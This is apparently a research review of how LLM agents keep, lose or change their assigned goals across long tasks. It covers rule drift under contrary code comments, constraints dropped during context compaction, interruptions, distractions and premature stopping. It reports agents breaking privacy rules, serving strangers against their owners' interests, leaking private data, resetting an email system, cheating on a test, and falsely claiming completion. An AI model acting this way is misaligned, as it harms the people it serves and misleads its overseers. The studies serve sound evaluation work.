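In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict in programming. They gave agents 12 requests in random order, with a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. One rule required the agent to export user records without anonymising them, because other systems needed the full data. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that external auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. A program then checked each piece of code for the forbidden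 or required text. Each combination of rule, comments and model had ten runs.

The comments swayed GPT-5 mini most easily. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, its violation rate rose from 0% at the first request to 100% by the ninth. It never broke the anonymisation rule without comments, but almost always broke it with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke rules when the comments argued for privacy, and it broke a rule requiring passwords in the code when they argued for security, but it kept following the efficiency rule. When the rules themselves favoured security or privacy, these two models hardly ever broke them, regardless of the comments.

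Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, exported personal data despite a rule that protected privacy. Its stated reason was to preserve the data for machine learning. Resistance to drift therefore depends on whether the assigned goal fits the model's training, so a test with one goal is weak evidence of how well the model will keep to another.

The reason for the increase over time is less clear. Saebo and colleagues list accumulated context as a cause of drift, but the agents also read more hostile comments as the run went on, so the arguments in those comments may matter more than the length of the context. The best evidence for dilution comes from runs without such comments, in which GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left out the passwords that the rule required. A second model read the transcripts and found no sign that the agents had planned the omissions. This could happen because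 the rule lost influence, or because an agent omitted a password once and then copied its own code.

Some of these violations may not be drift, because a legal notice could come from someone entitled to change the goal. A malicious contributor could also write one, and the agent cannot verify it. A careful employee would probably stop and ask, but the experiment doesn't count that as either keeping or breaking the rule.

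### Several objectives collapse into one

Most assignments have more than one part. The newsletter's owner may want many subscribers and few complaints, and an agent can drift by dropping one of these goals without adopting a new one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each task lasted 100 steps, and each model had ten attempts. At every step the model gave a number for each objective and received a separate reward for each. The rules and the full history stayed in the context window.

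In one task, the model had to keep one or two quantities near a target of 100 while random changes moved them up and down. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often succeeded for dozens of steps and then kept raising one quantity far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini increased its additions by five at a time until it was adding more than 300 per step. At step 99, with the other quantity six units from its target, it received a reward of 325 for the addition and a penalty of almost 110,000 for overshooting.

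Another task gave the model up to ten units per step to divide between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each total was its growth on a logarithmic scale, so every further unit was worth less than the last, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. Its growth rewards for the whole trial add up to

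$$\log_{1.01}\frac{1076}{110} + \log_{1.01}\frac{154}{120} \approx 254.$$

The same 1,000 units would have earned about 337 if both totals had ended at 615. By the last step, the penalty for imbalance was 460 per step, more than the trial's total growth reward. This penalty was in Haiku's context window, but Haiku still repeated the same answer. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

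The rules never left the context window, so compaction played no part, and dilution is an unlikely cause because the window was far from full. The repetition looks like self-imitation. In a third task, which involved harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini repeated the harvest sequence 2, 3, 4 from step 34 to the end, even after the supply had reached its maximum and the model could have taken more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider other explanations, such as training that rewards models for maximising a simple sum, but did not test them against each other. They publish examples without overall failure rates, so it is unclear how often this happens, especially in current models.

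### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Business simulations give agents a goal to pursue over months of simulated time. In the best-known one, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders products by email, sets prices and sends a subagent to fill the machine. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, variety, weekday and weather. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens, but it can store unlimited notes. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

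Each model had five runs. The table shows some of the averages, along with the worst result.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until the window was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
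| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

Many breakdowns began when the agent assumed, on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, that the goods had already arrived. It told the subagent to fill the machine and got an error. Waiting a little would have solved the problem, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In another run, o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, after giving up in one run, noticed that a delivery email was newer than its failed attempt to restock and began selling again.

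The goal was still present in these runs, since the harness prompted the agent to continue its mission whenever it stopped using tools. The agent had wrongly concluded that the goal was out of reach. Self-imitation may explain why it then refused hundreds of times in a row, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

They did examine whether breakdowns coincide with a full context window. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and they conclude that growing input can't be the whole explanation. The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it, because leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the figure to 0.81. Even the higher correlation would be little evidence that full windows cause breakdowns, because an agent that does a lot each day reaches both a full window and its 2,000th message in fewer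 simulated days.

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window had filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. In a separate test of GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, agents with larger windows did worse. Dilution would produce this result, but with five runs per setting and such a wide spread, it could be chance.

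These models are old, and newer simulations are harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a full simulated year, averages five runs per model, and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several newer successors. Business Arena simulates one shop that sells across borders, and E-Commerce Bench has up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Besides the final balance, Business Arena links gains and losses to particular actions, and E-Commerce Bench scores different parts of running the business separately. These added measures are more useful for studying goal persistence than a longer simulation, because a poor final balance could mean either that the agent set bad prices all year or that it stopped working in March.

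### What summaries leave out

The trading experiments and *BioBlue* kept the assigned goal in the context window, so they did not test whether it would be lost at compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss using *side constraints*, which are instructions about how to carry out a task, such as not to delete any emails until the user confirms.

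In one experiment, a user asked an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary produced by compaction had kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the constraint (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8%). Losing the constraint therefore made a violation much more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions without it. When the user repeated the constraint after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

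Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long records of chats, tool use and web research. Summaries of these records kept 17% of the constraints on average. In most cases, constraints near the end of the record survived more often, and labelling constraints as important also helped. In the tool-use records, the best summaries kept about 90% of the constraints when the text was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer when it was 100,000. Dilution can therefore cause constraints to be lost at compaction, because the model that writes the summary also has to find one sentence in a very long text. A small model that read only the user's messages and copied any constraints to a separate list kept more than 90%.

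The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for today's best agents, because most of the models that wrote the summaries were small and the constraints were often unrelated to the surrounding text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and real work. In one test, agents rebuilt an existing program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. To prevent cheating, they were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet, or write a program that merely wrapped or derived from the original. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

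Even so, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Across the models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Later summaries start from earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

This average hides large differences between models. If every rule had the same chance of surviving each compaction as it had of surviving the first, about 69%, then the share left after ten would be

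$$0.69^{10} \approx 0.02,$$

and the tenth summary would lack 2.9 rules. The actual loss was much slower, probably because some models tend to keep a rule once they have included it while others drop everything early. Part of the increase may also come from a change in the mix of models. The two GPT models compacted most often, so they probably wrote most of the late summaries.

Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. Of these, 81% were still in the next summary, although a second judge put the figure closer to 75%. Summaries dropped only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

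This is probably because an agent can recover the first kind of information from its files. Half-finished code shows what the program is supposed to do, but it doesn't show that the user wanted no changes to the database. This also explains why the loss barely affects test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But on one benchmark, where agents reproduce a research paper, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

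Agents began to cheat on the programming test before the first compaction, so lost rules do not explain why the cheating started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may even be less likely to include that rule in a summary. To show that compaction causes violations in strong agents, researchers would need to restore the missing rules in half of the summaries and compare later violations, much as Wang and colleagues did with the inbox.

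The newsletter agent is fairly unlikely to lose its target of 100 subscribers, since the target probably also appears in the plan file and on the dashboard. The ban on paid advertising may exist only in the user's first message. If a summary omits the ban, an agent with 60 subscribers on Friday could buy advertisements while still working towards its target.

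## What happens when a new request arrives in the middle of a task?

Compaction can change an agent's goal without anyone intending it. People also change goals on purpose, by sending the agent a message, and a long run gives them plenty of time to do so. Suppose four things appear in the newsletter agent's context window on Wednesday, while it is writing a guest article:

| What arrives | Kind of case | Suitable response |
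|---|---|---|
| The owner writes that only subscribers in Canada count | Legitimate revision of the goal | Adopt the new goal and check which finished and planned work still serves it |
| The owner asks for a short biography for a conference | Additional task from the same person | Do it now, do it later or explain that it won't fit, depending on the time left |
| A reader asks the agent to proofread his own newsletter | Request from someone without authority | Decline or refer it to the owner, then carry on |
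| A pop-up offers a free trial of a design tool | Irrelevant material in the environment | Close it and carry on |

An agent that follows every message it reads gets the first case right and the last two wrong, while an agent that ignores every message does the reverse. Compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of quality unless the test specifies which messages the agent should follow.

Real messages can be harder to classify. If the reader had written that the sign-up form was broken, the agent should have checked the form, because it can use information from a stranger without following that person's instructions. Attackers can also plant malicious instructions in web pages and emails, which is a large, separate security problem.

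### Changing the request halfway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests the first case with a benchmark called InterruptBench, which has 165 tasks on replica websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty version of the request and a follow-up message that corrected it. In an *addition*, the first request lacks a detail, in a *revision* it contains a mistake, and in a *retraction* it contains an extra requirement that the user later withdraws. The researchers checked all the messages by hand.

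They first ran the agent on the faulty request to see how many actions it took. They then replayed that run up to 60% of its length, inserted the follow-up and let the agent continue. If the first run had 20 actions, the message arrived after the twelfth. With $N$ tasks, and $\tau_i$ for the number of actions between the message and success on task $i$, the success rate within $k$ actions is

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i \le k].$$

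Success rates rose quickly for about ten actions and then levelled off. In the addition scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within 10 actions and 55% within 30. The table gives final success rates in per cent, calculated from the paper's counts of solved tasks. Figures in brackets are for agents that never received the follow-up.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
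| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

(Captions in the paper's appendix swap two labels for these counts, but only this reading matches its success curves.)

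The follow-up clearly helped every model. It is less clear how much the interruption hurt, because the agents shown in brackets never learned the full request. A comparison with agents that had the correct request from the start would measure this better. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Opus failed 45% of the tasks because it handles interruptions badly or because the tasks are hard.

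One failed run does show an agent mishandling a new request. The user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from a particular landmark. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. This closely resembles the mistake of the trading agents that recognised their new goal but kept the stocks they had bought for the old one.

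Agents sometimes failed a task after receiving a follow-up, even though they had solved the same task without one. When the follow-up was a retraction, Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of the 21 tasks it had solved without interruption, and Opus failed 6 of 50. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since an agent can also fail an uninterrupted second attempt.

In the addition scenario, the follow-up changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but every model wrote more text. Opus produced 138 more tokens per task (8%) and Haiku 1,699 more (44%). More than 90% of Haiku's increase came from the 99 tasks it failed both with and without the follow-up. With retractions, which make a request simpler, Opus used about eight fewer actions and 1,061 fewer tokens per task.

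Zou and colleagues also varied the timing. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and on 57% when it came at 80%. They conclude that strong models do better when the interruption comes later and weaker models do worse, but the claim about weaker models rests partly on doubtful figures. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results at three of the four positions, and Haiku's success rate at the 60% mark is 28% in the timing results but 38% in the main results, so someone may have copied the wrong rows.

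When the missing information came in three separate messages, Opus solved 42% of tasks, compared with 52% to 55% after a single message. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well with three messages as with one. DeepSeek solved one task fewer out of 165 after three messages than after two. Zou and colleagues treat this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is far too small to show that.

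Every follow-up in InterruptBench was designed to contain information the agent needed, so an agent that obeyed any message from anyone would not lose points for it. A high score therefore shows that an agent can update its goal, but not that it can ignore messages that would distract it from its task.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

An update can also arrive while a model is still working towards an answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) altered mathematics and programming problems, let a model write between 10% and 90% of its usual chain of intermediate steps, and then inserted the correct version of the problem into the chain. Accuracy fell most, by up to 60%, when the correction came late.

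When the correction came 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the resulting errors involved what the study calls *self-doubt*. The model questioned whether the correction was right and carried on with the original problem, although its instructions had warned it to expect updates. Adding a short statement in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, solved this on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones.

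This remedy has a drawback for agents. The model has not verified anything, so the same text after a stranger's message might make it accept that message too. Some doubt about a correction is reasonable if the model can't tell who sent it.

Asking a model to hurry can also make it less accurate. On hard problems, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this *panic* and found that it reduced accuracy by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, panicked on about 30% of competition mathematics problems when the request to hurry came 30% of the way through its reasoning, but on only 5% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often. In the negotiation experiment described earlier, signals of urgency helped agents close deals on time, so the effect of urgency seems to depend on whether the task mainly needs a decision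 or more thought.

Updating usually still took less reasoning than starting again. With the added text, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its original reasoning on the programming problems, even after a late correction.

The 60% drop is probably a poor guide to agents in a normal harness. Wu and colleagues inserted the corrections into the model's reasoning, whereas a harness usually delivers a message between actions. The models did better when the correction came as a new user message than when it was inserted without the added text. Wu and colleagues also couldn't interrupt the reasoning of the leading commercial models, whose developers don't give outsiders that access.

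### Requests from people without authority

In the AI Village's early months, visitors could still write to the agents in the chat. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that visitors could distract all of the agents during a 30-day charity fundraiser in spring 2025. They got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make arcade games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach mathematics in Spanish. The staff had to introduce chat moderation sooner than planned.

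Tekofsky, one of the organisers, judges that the agents mostly stayed on task, but she doesn't say how many hours they lost or how quickly they went back to fundraising. Visitors also helped the agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't deliver a thank-you email to a donor, a human had to point out that the agent had invented the address.

The first fundraiser brought in $1,984. The 2026 one raised $510, although the agents were much more capable and no visitors could distract them. AI Village attributes the fall mainly to weaker public interest, partly because people could no longer talk to the agents. The novelty had also worn off, so the two totals can't show how much closing the chat reduced donations. Closing it also removed visitors' corrections and encouragement along with their distracting requests.

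The agents have also handled legitimate revisions to their instructions well. In December 2025 they were sending thank-you emails to strangers as acts of kindness, and a staff member told them to stop sending unsolicited email. According to the summary on AI Digest, they ended their campaigns and began preparing contributions to other people's code projects. About half an hour later he ruled those out too, and they stopped again. With their main options gone, they fell back on writing documents and produced a field guide to kindness with appendices and a decision tree.

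Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, looked more closely at authority. Their agents ran on separate virtual machines with email, a chat server and long-term memory. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an *owner*, who configured it and controlled its permissions. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often acting as *non-owners*, who had no such authority.

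The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look harmful. They listed and transferred files. One non-owner asked an agent to find a way to put an image on the web, a task that didn't benefit the agent's owner. Another told the agent Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to the requester, and later the full text of nine messages.

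The agents sometimes refused requests, but their refusals depended more on how suspicious a request looked than on who had sent it. An agent called Doug declined a non-owner's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process. Another agent refused to give out a social security number when asked for it directly, but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

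In the most destructive case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the non-owner's approval it reset its entire local email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email was still on the provider's server.

These are case studies by people who were looking for failures, and Shapira and colleagues do not estimate how often they occur. Most of the agents' actions began with a message from a human, so the agents were rarely in the middle of a long assignment. The study shows that agents will work for strangers to their owner's detriment, but not how much this would delay a main task.

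### Distractions on the screen and the way back

An agent may click on an advert, even though ignoring it doesn't require judging anyone's authority. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed ten models 1,198 screenshots containing something irrelevant, such as a coupon or a chat message about another task, and asked for the next action. GPT-4o followed the distraction in 9% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%.

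Those models are long out of date, but one result may still matter. On screens with pop-ups, GPT-4o followed the distraction in 7% of cases when it had only the screenshot and in 26% when it also had a list of the available actions. The list did help GPT-4o identify valid actions, almost eliminating invalid answers. However, *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) cites work in which agents were more robust when they received a structured text description of the page as well as the screenshot.

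A test with single screenshots can't show whether an agent would have returned to its task. Newer benchmarks let the run continue. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without 42 types of disturbance. Most of the agents used GPT-5.5, and one used Claude Opus 4.8. With disturbances, the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three attempts fell by between 14% and 79%, depending on the agent.

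Not all of this is due to distraction. Some of the disturbances, such as larger text or a rotated screen, only make the interface harder to use. Each run also ended after ten steps, so an agent could close a pop-up, go straight back to work and still run out of steps. The desktop tasks in *ENVS* (2026) better isolate the effect of interruptions. A simulated colleague works in other programs and triggers notifications but never touches the files that matter to the task, and the agent can recover from any disturbance in a few actions.

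Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on whether agents return to a task after an interruption. In *AndroidReality*, they gave 116 phone tasks to eight open-source agents with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and added one disturbance to each task. Overall success fell by 13 to 36 percentage points. Adverts, consent forms, notifications and similar interruptions lowered it by 2 to 30 points. Some agents closed them at once, while others treated them as part of the task and worked through one dialog after another until they had used up most of their steps.

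Even agents that closed the interruption correctly sometimes resumed at the wrong step or stopped too early, and so failed tasks they had completed in an uninterrupted run. Liu and colleagues call the share of these failures non-trivial and suggest that the interruption disrupted the agent's memory of its goal. As with the retractions, chance may explain some of these failures.

A fair measure of this effect would compare repeated runs of the same tasks:

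$$\text{cost of returning} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{no interruption}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{interruption closed}).$$

The interrupted runs would need a few extra steps to make up for those spent on the interruption. If an agent then completed 60% of the tasks undisturbed and 50% after closing a pop-up, the drop of 10 percentage points would be due to the agent resuming the tasks badly. The same method would work for a stranger's request that the agent had correctly declined.

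### Commitment and reconsideration

Philosophers and computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a settled plan, not just a strong desire. People need such plans because they don't have time to weigh every option at every moment. Once someone intends to finish an article by Friday, they have to work out details such as when to write, and they rule out options that conflict with the plan. They can reconsider it, but they need a reason to.

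A year later, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this into a design for artificial agents. A filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets through the few important enough to consider anyway. For the newsletter agent, the filter should stop the proofreading request, and the override should let through the owner's message about Canada.

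Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave commitment a logical form in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In their definition, an agent has a *persistent goal* $p$ if it believes that $p$ is not yet true, wants it to become true, and keeps this goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that it never will be. A second version makes the goal depend on a reason $q$. If $B$ stands for "the agent believes", the agent may then drop the goal only when

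$$B(p)\ \lor\ B(\text{never } p)\ \lor\ B(\text{not } q).$$

Suppose $p$ is "the newsletter has 100 subscribers by Sunday" and $q$ is "the owner wants this". The owner's message about Canada makes $q$ false, so the agent should replace its goal. The reader's request, the pop-up and the owner's request for a biography affect none of the three conditions, so the agent should keep its goal, though the biography gives it a second goal to fit in.

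The definition depends on what the agent believes, even if the belief is wrong, so the vending machine agents that mistakenly concluded their business had failed would have been entitled to give up. The definition also doesn't require the agent to work on its goal at any particular time. The newsletter agent could do favours for strangers all week without dropping its goal of 100 subscribers, until the goal became impossible on Sunday.

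How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how quickly its surroundings change. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) with a simulated agent that earned points by reaching holes in a grid before they disappeared. *Bold* agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time on planning. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared. Bold agents improved if they also reconsidered as soon as their target disappeared.

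A rough calculation shows why the best rate varies. Suppose an agent reconsiders every $n$ steps, reconsidering takes as long as $c$ steps of work, and each step brings a small probability $\lambda$ of a change that makes the plan useless. On average the agent notices such a change $n/2$ steps late, so its loss per step is about

$$\frac{c}{n} + \frac{\lambda n}{2}, \quad\text{which is smallest at}\quad n = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}.$$

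With $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps. If such changes become four times as common, it should reconsider every 10 steps.

Language model agents are hard to place on this scale. The model sees any new message before its next action, so it has as many chances to reconsider as a cautious agent. But self-imitation can keep it on an old course for hundreds of steps, like a bold agent walking towards a hole that has disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff's result on vanished targets suggests that a harness should prompt the model to explicitly reconsider when something relevant happens, such as a message from the owner, and hold other messages until the agent has finished its current task.

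### When one extra task fits and two do not

The owner's request for a biography is legitimate, so the newsletter agent has to work out whether it has time to write it. The interruption studies above don't test this decision, and the independent tasks in the queues described earlier had no individual deadlines.

Suppose the guest article is worth 6 if it is on time and nothing if it is late. Without interruptions, the agent will finish it one hour before the deadline, so it has one hour of *slack*. Each new request is worth 1 and takes 0.75 hours, with half an hour for the request itself and a quarter of an hour to reread the article and find where to continue.

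| Requests accepted before finishing the article | Hours spent on them | Slack left | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Two | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The first request adds 1 to the total and the second subtracts 5, although the two look identical when they arrive. An agent that considers each request separately accepts both, because each looks useful and takes less than an hour. To refuse the second, the agent has to know that only a quarter of an hour is left, and it may not know this if compaction has removed the first request from its context window.

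Two half-hour requests would not fit into the spare hour because returning to the article also takes time, which is easy to overlook. Doing both in a row would save one of the two returns, but the requests and the remaining return would still take 1.25 hours and make the article late.

Real estimates are also uncertain. If $p$ is the probability that accepting the first request makes the article late, the expected value of accepting is

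$$1 + 6(1 - p),$$

which is greater than 6 only if $p$ is below one sixth. The agent should therefore decline if it is only 80% sure that the request will fit, even though it would probably finish both. An agent that overestimates how long work takes, as models did in the timing experiments described earlier, will decline some requests that would have fitted. This costs 1 each time, much less than the 5 it would lose by accepting one too many.

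Accepting a request also uses slack that the agent might need for a better one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner will soon ask for something worth 3 that also takes 0.75 hours. Keeping the hour free is then worth 1.5 on average, more than the biography is worth, so the agent should wait.

Often the agent doesn't have to choose. If the requests can wait until the article is finished, it only needs to note them down and tell the owner when they will be done. It then earns 8 without putting the article at risk.

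## Why do agents stop too early, or carry on too long?

Putting the biography off until the guest article is finished works only if the agent can tell when the article is done. Otherwise, it may send the editor an incomplete article, or delay the biography by continuing to revise one that was ready on Wednesday.

A run can end in four ways. The model can give a final answer, or ask the user a question and wait. The run can also use up its budget of steps, tokens or money, or the harness can stop it, for example when a program confirms that the goal is met.

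In most harnesses, the model decides when a run ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks. Thirteen end a normal run on a signal from the model, three rely on program logic or a counter, and one could not be classified from its documentation. In some frameworks the signal is an agreed phrase or a call to a "finish" tool, but more often it is a reply without a tool call. An agent that writes "Next I'll email the editors" and doesn't call its email tool may therefore end its run by accident. The coding agent OpenHands records such a run as finished, although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. When Wang and colleagues ran simulated scheduling and support jobs in which a reply without a tool call ended the run, 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have acted.

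### Counting only what a verifier accepts

It is easier to say whether an agent stopped at the right moment if its goal is a number. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, study goals of this kind, where the agent has to produce $N$ valid items and a verifier checks each one. Let $D_t$ be the set of distinct items the agent has submitted by step $t$, and let $V(x) = 1$ if the verifier accepts item $x$. Verified progress is

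$$\text{valid}_t = |\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}|,$$

and the goal is met once $\text{valid}_t \ge N$. Three measures describe what can go wrong:

- *False completion*: the agent ends the run by claiming success while $\text{valid}_t < N$, as Cursor's overloaded planner did.
- *Premature stopping*: the agent ends the run without such a claim, or asks the user something, while $\text{valid}_t < N$.
- *Reported-count error*: the gap between the number the agent reports and the verified number, divided by the target:

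$$\frac{|\text{reported} - \text{valid}|}{\max(1, N)}.$$

Suppose the newsletter agent has to find working email addresses for 100 editors. It submits 96, but 10 are repeats and 6 are dead, so only 80 count. If it announces that all 100 are ready, it has made a false completion with an error of 0.2. If it reports 80 and asks whether that is enough, its error is zero, but it has stopped prematurely.

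Counting every question as a failure would be too strict for most real assignments, where the agent may need to ask, for example, whether editors outside Canada count. It is reasonable in a test with clear instructions and a fixed target.

### PushBench and its three controllers

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, PushBench, around these definitions. In its collection tasks, the agent searches a snapshot of one of three open-source Python projects for files or other items that fit a description, and submits their identifiers. It can submit several identifiers in one step. The 36 collection tasks are split evenly between targets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items, with limits of 30 to 180 steps. In the work-unit tasks, the agent gets a backlog of small jobs, such as correcting a file's metadata or checking a column in a table. A job counts only after its checker accepts it. The 24 backlogs have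 targets of 3 to 20 jobs and limits of 30 to 160 steps.

Cai and colleagues deliberately kept the individual items easy. If each one required serious programming, an agent that delivered 40 out of 100 might have run into problems it couldn't solve. With easy items, a shortfall is more likely to mean that the agent repeated itself, lost count or gave up.

The experiment compares three *controllers*. A controller is the part of the harness that carries out the model's proposed actions and can block or change them.

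- The standard controller carries out whatever the model proposes.
- The gated controller also refuses to end the run, or to pass a question to the user, before the verifier has confirmed enough items.
- The tracking controller adds a record of progress. In collection tasks it removes items the agent has already submitted, and when the agent repeats a search, it moves on to the next page of results that the agent hasn't seen. In work-unit tasks it steers the agent back to the first unfinished job and makes it run the checker after an edit.

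None of them can see the hidden list of correct answers. They know only how the verifier responded to what the agent submitted.

The next table gives the percentage of collection tasks completed. In every column but the last, the first figure comes from a plain harness and the second from one built on the LangGraph library. The last column gives figures for two harnesses with a general-purpose memory and the standard controller, first Letta and then LangGraph with memory.

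| Model | Standard | Gated | Tracking | General memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3, 8 | 8, 3 | 72, 72 | 0, 6 |
| gpt-4.1 | 31, 31 | 33, 39 | 72, 72 | 44, 47 |
| gpt-5.4 | 31, 17 | 47, 22 | 69, 78 | 72, 72 |

Under the standard controller in LangGraph, gpt-4.1-mini never stopped early, but it used up its budget in 92% of runs, mostly by submitting the same items repeatedly. The much stronger gpt-5.4 stopped early in 58% of runs and ran out of steps in 25%. It also often repeated itself, though the paper reports duplicate rates of both 66% and 87% for these runs and doesn't explain the difference.

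The gate can only help with early stopping, and only if the agent does something useful with the extra steps. In the plain harness, where gpt-5.4 rarely submitted duplicates, the gate raised its success from 31% to 47%. In LangGraph the gain was much smaller, because the agent carried on without knowing which items it had already submitted. For gpt-4.1 in LangGraph, the gate added 8 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 22), so it may have had no effect. The tracking controller added 42 points (interval 28 to 58) and eliminated duplicate submissions.

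Success rates were lower on work units. Only the tracking controller completed any backlogs without a general-purpose memory, and it completed the same share in both harnesses.

| Model | Standard | Gated | Tracking | Letta | LangGraph with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 21 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 50 | 8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 46 | 42 |

The gate made agents that had stopped too early carry on to no effect, and every gated run exhausted its budget. The gate also had hardly any false claims to block. Under the standard controller, the detailed results list no false completions on work units. The only false completions came from LangGraph with memory, in four of 24 runs each for gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1.

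These zeros are hard to explain by a lack of persistence alone. Without tracking, gpt-5.4 got no jobs accepted in 96 runs, although the smallest target was three easy jobs. With Letta's memory, the same model completed 46% of the backlogs. It seems likelier that the model never learned how to check and submit work properly in the two simpler harnesses.

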